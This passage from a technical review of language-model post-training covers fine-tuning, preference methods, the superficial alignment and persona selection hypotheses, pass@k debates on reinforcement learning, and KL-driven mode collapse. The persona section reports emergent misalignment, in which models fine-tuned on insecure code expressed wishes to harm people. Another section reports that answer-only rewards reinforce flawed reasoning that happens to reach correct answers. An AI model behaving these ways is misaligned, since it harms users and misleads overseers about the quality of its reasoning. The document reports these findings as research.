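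These methods have the same optimum in theory, but reaching it would take unlimited computing and data that cover every kind of answer. Tajwar and colleagues compared several of them on small artificial problems and on two sets of preference data for language models. All the methods started from the same comparisons, but those that sampled new answers from the model during training, or that lowered the probability of bad answers as DPO does, generally beat fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone.

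The advantage was largest when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. When it already gave them often, simple fine-tuning worked well. According to the researchers, the better methods quickly move probability onto some of the good answers, while fine-tuning pushes toward all of them at once.

### What the stages add in practice

Lambert gives the sizes of three well-known recipes, which show how the balance has changed since 2022.

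| Model | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 10,000 examples | 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for the training against it | None |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million examples | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Over 100,000 examples at first, about 800,000 later | Part of the last stage | A long run until progress stopped, then part of the last stage |

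In Tülu 3, the preference stage substantially raised scores on conversation tests and added to the gains in mathematics and coding from fine-tuning. The last stage, which trained only on mathematics prompts, improved the model's mathematics while preserving its other abilities.

The gain attributed to each stage depends on the order of the stages. If reinforcement learning came first, its measured gain would include some of what fine-tuning now contributes, such as giving the answer in a format that the test can score.

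Post-training can produce a large overall gain even when the base model hardly changes. The average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, on a set of common benchmarks rose from 35 in the first version to 48 in the second, mainly because of new post-training.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured SmolLM3, an open three-billion-parameter model from 2025, before and after post-training. They used the best prompts and extra training they could find for both versions, and the top score still rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly. These figures cover post-training as a whole, and they probably overstate its effect because the post-training data included training material for both tests.

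### The case that post-training is shallow

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. They tested this by training a model on 1,000 examples.

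Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of commercial models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples. Zhou and colleagues separately checked 50 of LIMA's responses and judged that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent.

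This was a strong result for so little data, but the comparisons counted ties in the small model's favour, and GPT-4 still won outright 57% of the time. The test prompts came from Reddit and the researchers' own interests. People can judge answers to such prompts largely by their form, and the hypothesis predicts that a few examples can teach form.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the same text so far and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were largely related to style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were concentrated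 near the start of an answer.

These percentages overstate how similar the two models' answers are. The base model always continued from text that the chat model had written, so the comparison doesn't test whether it could produce a good answer on its own. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the base model would match the chat model for 20 tokens in a row only about 0.6% of the time. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer, including whether it becomes a plan or a guess.

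Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because the base model wrote the whole answer. The researchers put short instructions and three example answers before each request. The examples acknowledged the question, listed details and ended with a summary. This prompt was enough to make good conversational answers usual. By the researchers' own evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat some post-trained versions, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

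### Later tests of the claim

For harder tasks, a model needs to learn more than a good response style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task. The task-specific examples worked far better for both school mathematics and questions that need several steps of reasoning.

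Lambert objects to the hypothesis on similar grounds. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a lot and improve its scores on tests of conversation, but those gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. He thinks the idea that post-training only draws out what a model can already do fits light training recipes better than the latest ones, which use far more computing.

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the word with a measurement. They looked for the shortest program that uses a given model to reach a target score. The program can include a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of adjusted parameters, so they could compare very different ways of adapting a model by length.

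Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. So a very small amount of information produced most of the improvement, at least for this model and test.

The last part of the gain could require a much longer program. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. The post-trained model usually produced output that the base model produced only after extensive adjustment. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

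Measurements inside models also support the hypothesis only in part. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained models using probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. Probes trained on one version generally worked on the other when applied to activity from the prompt's text. But when the model had to answer, less of the information was available after post-training in some models, including Olmo 3 Think. Post-training largely preserved the representation of the text but changed how the model used it.

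### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one called the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, credit earlier writers for the idea, including the pseudonymous janus, who wrote the 2022 essay *Simulators*.

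Under the strictest form of this account, post-training changes only the weights in the mixture of authors. In the earlier corpus, careful programmers had a bug rate of 10% and careless ones had a bug rate of 50%. Training on five correct functions would raise the weight of the careful programmers from 50% to 95% and lower the expected bug rate from 30% to 12%. If careful programmers also document their code, the documentation would improve too, even though nobody trained the model on it.

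Selecting authors, however strictly, could never bring the bug rate below 10%, because no author in the mixture has a lower rate. The optimum under a reward can have a lower bug rate because it selects individual answers.

There is good evidence that training a model in one habit also gives it others. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues explain this by pointing out that slipping a security hole into somebody's program is what a malicious person would do. Much the same training no longer had this effect when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. If the models had learned only a habit of writing bad code, the effect should have been the same in both cases.

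*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that even when models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled.

Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers can find a direction in this activity that corresponds to a trait, and strengthen the trait by adding that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in pre-training still worked on the finished model. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes on base models detected emotion in text as well as probes on their instruction-tuned versions.

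These results show that post-training reuses material from pre-training, but not that it selects a whole character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers, and the results fit that description at least as well. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

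The selected character seems to depend heavily on the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, it treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook and continued with lines of file metadata, much as a base model might.

Post-training can also affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variations of this test, the pre-trained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If post-training changed only the Assistant's character, it should not affect a coin flip in a user's message, although Marks and colleagues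 suggest that the character's traits may leak into other text.

Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack, often connected with refusals. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, in addition to selecting a worse character.

The account is hard to refute because it can explain even behaviour that no human character would show. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then retracted that answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to a model with limited abilities portraying its character badly. They may be right, but then the account explains a model's manner better than its skill. Selecting a mathematician character from the corpus does not help a model with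 a problem that it cannot work through as any character.

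## Can reinforcement learning take a model beyond what pre-training made possible?

A checkable reward selects whole answers rather than characters, so reinforcement learning might give a model abilities that selecting a character can't. Some researchers think it only makes the base model's occasional good answers common, while others think it also leads to good answers that the base model would almost never have given.

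Under both views, reinforcement learning raises a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem, so ordinary test results can't show which is right. The views differ on whether the base model catches up when it gets hundreds of attempts. If the first view is right, it does, and developers who want models to solve harder problems need better pre-training more than better reinforcement learning.

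### What "practically never" means

A model gives every token some chance of being picked, because the exponential function that turns its raw scores into probabilities is never zero. With unlimited attempts, every model would therefore solve every problem. Picking tokens uniformly at random would too, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer only about once in $10^{50}$ attempts.

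The dispute is therefore about realistic numbers of draws, and failing on all of them doesn't rule out a small chance of success. If a base model fails 256 times in a row on a problem, its chance of success per draw could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Suppose training then raises that chance to 50%. It is partly a choice of words whether to call this a new ability or an old one made reliable, but experiments can estimate how much the chance changed.

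### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other groups had trained from them using only reinforcement learning. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one pair on problems with pictures, but the starting models in those pairs had already had some post-training.

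The trained models did better on a single draw, by nearly 30 points in one comparison. With tens or hundreds of draws, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 draws. Results on the programming and picture tests were similar.

An invented test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but removes a habit needed to solve the second problem, so the trained model never solves it.

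| Draws per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 32 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The real models changed in a similar way. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, and more had a rate of zero. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

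Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 draw | Omni-MATH, 256 draws | MATH500, 1 draw | MATH500, 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

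After 150 steps, the two models were about level at 256 draws, so these numbers don't show that the base model always wins in the end. Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 draws, the models trained with all six scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, and three did on Omni-MATH. The clear loss came with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-draw score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, which suggests that the model was increasingly fitting its training problems.

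They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. For two AIME problems, they found that these solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more predictable solutions, and concluded that the base model could already produce them. But perplexity averages over tokens. If one decisive step in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore have a typical perplexity even if the base model would almost never take the step that makes it work.

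Training on text from outside the model can raise its success at large numbers of draws. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of draws that Yue and colleagues tested. They therefore regard this training, called distillation, as fundamentally different from reinforcement learning on a model's own answers.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

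An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because a model can reach the right answer without reasoning correctly. They counted a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct.

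They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but by the stricter count the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of draws up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition set, since the base model soon found sound solutions to those problems. The trained model was no better on Minerva.

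The result depends on how Wen and colleagues judged the solutions. There were far too many for people to read, so they used an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model to check them. The model checked each solution several times, and the gap on AIME remained even when a solution had to pass every check. The researchers also read some of the hardest cases themselves. Still, they counted reasoning as correct only if it was complete, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for a valid idea.

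Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six difficult AIME problems they could judge. This is a small sample from a different model, but their programming results are stronger evidence, because the curves crossed there too and a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. Other programming results point the other way. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which Wen and colleagues cite, reported gains in pass@k up to 1,024 draws and a lasting lead over the starting model on a programming test. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the crossing in mathematics.

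Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of a model's solutions are sound. The average reward is then 0.41. Sound solutions average 0.49 above that and flawed ones 0.21 below, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. But training also rewards flawed solutions that reach the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

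### What reinforcement learning amplifies

Most of these studies use Qwen models, whose developer hasn't disclosed all the mathematics and code in the pre-training data, so outsiders can't check whether a strategy that appears after reinforcement learning was already in that data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, on public data. The data included up to three collections of solved problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language.

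They then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K and tracked the format of the answers. Within the first pass through the problems, a model typically came to use one format almost exclusively, and its accuracy rose most during that shift. Success with 64 draws fell slightly by the end, as the first view predicts.

Reinforcement learning usually settled on the format that had worked best for the base model, even if it wasn't the most common. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and ended up using TinyGSM, which was more accurate. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the model settled on that format and finished with lower accuracy. Model size also affected the outcome, as larger models tended to settle on ordinary language.

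Reinforcement learning did more than select a format. A model pre-trained only on TinyGSM still improved with it, and practice on school problems also improved results on harder competition problems. The experiment also doesn't rule out new strategies, because formats are much easier to recognise than the ideas inside a solution, and models this small solve few problems that would need a new strategy.

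### Problems the base model fails

The strongest evidence for the second view comes from artificial tasks on which the base model fails every attempt. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems like this, where models earned almost no reward for a long time during reinforcement learning and then abruptly climbed to nearly perfect accuracy, which lucky guessing can't explain.

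A model can learn from almost no reward because training draws far more answers than a test does. Yue and colleagues' runs drew eight answers to each of 128 problems at every step, or about 460,000 answers in 450 steps. A technique that turns up once in 100,000 answers would appear four or five times in that many. A test that draws 256 answers to one problem would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Once training has rewarded the technique, the model becomes more likely to use it, so the next success comes sooner. This could produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. In that case, the base model would have had a tiny chance of succeeding from the start, and the test would have drawn too few answers to detect it.

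Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to use something it can already write. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training puzzles left out one pattern of calculation, dividing two numbers and adding a third, and every longer pattern built on it. The model still learned to produce the missing patterns. The base model could write them too, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

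Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) ran reinforcement learning for longer and, by Wen and colleagues' account, found new patterns of reasoning but also a loss in pass@k. *ProRL* explains earlier results by arguing that most researchers had trained on a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run is evidence against this explanation, but it used one small set of mathematics problems, so it doesn't test training that is both longer and broader.

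Tasks that require several steps of tool use may also differ from written mathematics. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. In the hardest of their three groups of questions, the model had to find one fact before it could search for the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it first had to find out who the director was. They sampled 64 attempts per question, each with up to five rounds of search.

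| 100 questions of each kind | Solved before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on expert examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks like the dependent searches. Their comparison with fine-tuning supports this better than their comparison with the starting model. On the dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Between the two trained models, the split was nine to one in favor of reinforcement learning. The mathematics row provides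 little evidence about reinforcement learning for mathematics, because the training contained none.

Other recent tests agree with Yue and colleagues. When Verma trained Qwen3-14B, its success rate rose 2.1 points with a single draw but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 draws. He concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. But 20 and 19 problems out of 30 would give those percentages, so the drop may reflect a single problem.

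*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The researchers attribute most of the gain from short training to better formatting, and a smaller part of the gain from sustained training to better reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions. Trained models clearly outperformed untrained ones with up to 64 attempts per question, but their lead was smaller at 256. The paper concludes that training made stored facts easier to retrieve and mostly didn't add new ones.

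Both groups of results may be right. School mathematics and well-known facts are common in pre-training data, so base models already produce correct answers occasionally, and reinforcement learning can make them common. The artificial programming problems were chosen because base models produced no correct answers to them.

### Combining separate skills

A model could solve new problems just by learning to combine steps it already has. The evidence on this is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but it almost never carried over to the combined problems. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the practised one.

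Models learn to combine skills better by practicing combined tasks than by practicing each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one trained on isolated skills and one on tasks that chained them. Only the second became much better at chained tasks, including some with longer chains than those in training, and it largely kept or improved the separate skills.

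Some models may also need to see examples that combine skills before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), fine-tuning on two-part problems allowed reinforcement learning to extend the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning on the longer problems did not help, even though the model could do each part alone.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It used invented biographies and questions that required a model to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. Fine-tuning directly on combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning did much better on the new ones, provided that the model had first mastered each skill separately. This partly conflicts with *Select and Improve*, where mastering the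 parts was not enough. The tasks were different, and reinforcement learning can rarely reward a combination that the model almost never attempts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled all three stages and found that models could carry their reasoning over to rare contexts only if pre-training had included a little data from those contexts. With the same amount of compute, adding a mid-training stage before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

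### How repeated rounds could compound

In the earlier calculation with a penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, no answer could become more than about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model. If developers make the trained model the new reference and train again, the same limit applies relative to the new reference. Suppose one answer scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and the base model gives the scoring answer once in 100 million draws. If each round reaches its optimum, that answer's probability would be 0.00015% after one round, 0.02% after two, 3% after three and 83% after four.

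The formula alone gives repeated rounds no special advantage, because four rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ have the same optimum as one round at 0.05. It also assumes that training finds the optimum, which can't happen if the model never samples the answer. As Chen and colleagues note, researchers believe that this kind of training needs some coverage of good answers, though the theory is less complete than it is for best-of-N.

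Repeated rounds of training help when easier problems prepare the model for harder ones. Suppose a difficult problem takes three steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It would solve the problem once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. But if an easier problem needs only one of those steps, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would include a correct answer. If training on such problems raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the model will solve the difficult problem 12.5% of the time and can start learning from it directly. This calculation assumes that steps practised separately still work together, which the experiments on combining skills put in doubt.

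Ordinary reinforcement learning already samples from the latest version of the model at every step, and in Yue and colleagues' runs this did not raise success at 256 draws. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, think this is because a model learns nothing from problems it always gets wrong. They therefore ran three rounds of training, and began each by drawing 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the current model could solve. They chose 20 problems near that limit, half that the model rarely solved and half that it never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those problems, then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

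Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised average success at 256 draws by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So a model's practical limit can rise over several rounds. But the teacher's solutions came from outside the model, as they do in distillation, so the gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can raise that limit. Running the same three rounds without a teacher would show how much the repetition contributed.

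### New mathematics as evidence

When a commercial model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, its output has clearly gone beyond typical human text. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the objection that a model can reach right answers through wrong reasoning doesn't apply. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since it can reward proofs and numerical answers, but the proof alone doesn't show that it was responsible.

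But two of the chess models described earlier played better than every player in their training data without any reinforcement learning, so pre-training and a suitable sampling method can sometimes be enough. Besides reinforcement learning, a finished mathematical system has had selected pre-training data, fine-tuning and usually many attempts per problem, any of which might have made the difference. A proof on its own is therefore evidence about the whole system. To find out which stage made the proof possible, the system's developers would have to give the same problem to the base model, with the best prompt they could find, the same checker and at least as many attempts, and publish how often it succeeded.

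## Why does post-training push a model towards a few kinds of answer?

After long reinforcement learning, a model can solve more problems than before on the first attempt but fewer within hundreds of attempts, which suggests that it has concentrated on fewer kinds of answer. Researchers often explain this by calling the objective mode-seeking, meaning that it tends to concentrate a model on one or a few peaks of a target distribution. This is only part of the explanation, because the target can already be narrow before training starts, and the route training takes can narrow the model further than the target requires.

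### Two measures of mismatch

Let $p$ be the target distribution and $q$ the model's. The two KL divergences between them are

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL weights each answer by how often the target gives it, while reverse KL weights it by how often the model gives it. Suppose the target gives each of two good answers 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time.

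| | Good answer A | Bad answer | Good answer B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Peaked model | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The uniform model has the lower forward KL, and the peaked model has the lower reverse KL. The uniform model gives the bad answer about 17 times as often as it should, which adds 0.94 to its reverse KL but hardly affects its forward KL. The peaked model gives answer B about a tenth as often as it should, which adds 1.12 to its forward KL but slightly lowers its reverse KL.

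Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL from the chosen examples to the model, while reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty minimises reverse KL to the reward-weighted optimum derived earlier. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) therefore describes both RLHF and DPO as mode-seeking, as is standard.

### When the direction matters

A model that matched the target exactly, giving the three answers 49%, 2% and 49% of the time, would score zero on both measures. The measures disagree about the other two models only because neither model matches the target.

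In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate this using a target distribution with two peaks. When they fitted a single bell curve to it, reverse KL put the curve on one peak and forward KL stretched it over both. When they used a model that could give every outcome its own probability, it reproduced both peaks well with either measure. They consider large language models this flexible, so they think the direction of the KL explains little of the narrowing.

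But that holds only if training gets all the way to the optimum. Tajwar and colleagues give the slope of each measure with respect to $f_j$, the model's raw score for answer $j$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial f_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial f_j} = q_j\left[\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \text{reverse KL}\right]$$

Training moves each answer's score in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model has come to give 97.9% probability to answer A, 2% to the bad answer and 0.1% to answer B. Forward KL then pushes B's score up with a strength of 0.489, and reverse KL with a strength of only 0.007. The push from reverse KL is about 70 times weaker because its formula multiplies the push by the model's own probability for B. A model trained on reverse KL can therefore keep giving a good answer almost no probability for a long time, even though the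 optimum gives that answer 49%.

### Equal rewards, unequal growth

Suppose a question has two correct answers, each with a reward of 1. A model that gives each answer half the time and a model that always gives the first both have an expected reward of 1, so maximising reward alone doesn't favour either model.

During training, though, a more common answer gets a stronger push than an equally good but rarer one, because the slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's raw score is $q_j(r_j - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. For example, if a model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 5% and a wrong answer 75%, the first push on A is 0.15 and the first push on B is 0.0375. If training follows these slopes in small steps until the model is right 99% of the time, A ends at about 97% and B at about 2%. A starts four times as common as B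 and ends about 50 times as common, although their rewards are equal throughout.

This calculation assumes that each answer has an independent score, which isn't true of real answers, and real training estimates the slopes from a limited number of samples. Sampling can make the imbalance worse, because an answer that is never sampled never earns a reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the collapse among outcomes of similar quality comes from the goal of maximising expected reward, rather than from poor exploration, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

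### What the penalty preserves

With a KL penalty, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For any two answers, the rescaling cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two answers keep their original ratio at every value of $\beta$. If one correct answer was originally 15 times as common as another, it stays 15 times as common, even though both become more frequent as the wrong answers disappear.

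If the rewards differ, a small $\beta$ can turn a slight difference in reward into a huge difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers that start out equally likely but differ in reward by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the optimal policy makes the better answer $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely as the other, so it almost never gives the other. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that judges prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time.

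When the better answer is also the rarer one, exactly one value of $\beta$ makes the two equally likely. That value is the difference in reward divided by the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities. For clear and clumsy code in the earlier example, it is $0.4/\log 2$, or about 0.58. Clear and clumsy code then each have a probability of 28%, but the common wrong answer still has 35%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 cuts the wrong answer to 7%, but it also makes clear code nearly four times as likely as clumsy code. A developer who adjusts only $\beta$ therefore can't set the quality and the variety of the answers separately.

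### Is the collapse built in?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue from the ratio formula that common forms of reinforcement learning have a narrow optimum by construction, so even perfect training on unlimited data would produce a narrow model. They identify two such situations:

- The penalty is weak and the rewards vary.
- The correct answers all have the same reward but very different starting probabilities.

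Replacing the usual penalty with a forward KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. The optimum then has a different form,

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their original ratio. In the coding example at $\beta = 0.2$, this optimum gives 75% clear code, 9% clumsy code, 12% common wrong answers and 4% irrelevant ones, compared with 73%, 20%, 7% and 1% under the usual penalty. The forward penalty keeps more of the bad answers without making the correct ones any more varied. As the conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), puts it, the choice of penalty determines the shape of the target as well as the measure that training minimises.

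The argument depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, a definition they describe as informal. By this standard, a base model that gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another already lacks variety, and an optimum that keeps this ratio doesn't remove any. Their result for equal rewards therefore explains why reinforcement learning fails to restore variety, but not why a trained model would have less variety among its correct answers than its base model had. That loss requires either unequal rewards or training that misses its optimum.

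*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for the optimum but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. Both conclusions follow from their definitions of mode collapse. But nobody will ever sample an answer that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than another, so the definition that counts this as collapse is more helpful for users.

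The main experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the optimum is only part of the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary penalties, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. The other collapsed runs must have settled on 2, but no value of $\beta$ has an optimum that favours 2, because equal rewards can't reverse the base model's preference.

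Uneven growth during training could produce this result, and a weak penalty would do little to undo it. In the example of answers A and B, suppose the wrong answers are gone and the model gives A 98% of the time and B 2%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum is 80% A and 20% B, but the penalty's push on B's score is only about 0.00005, roughly 1/3,000 of the reward's first push on A.

On open-ended requests, the collapse was much milder. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to each prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 and 3.88 after it with two ordinary methods, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while variety in wording rose. Evidently, an objective whose optimum is a narrow range of answers doesn't always produce a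 model with a narrow range in a training run of normal length.

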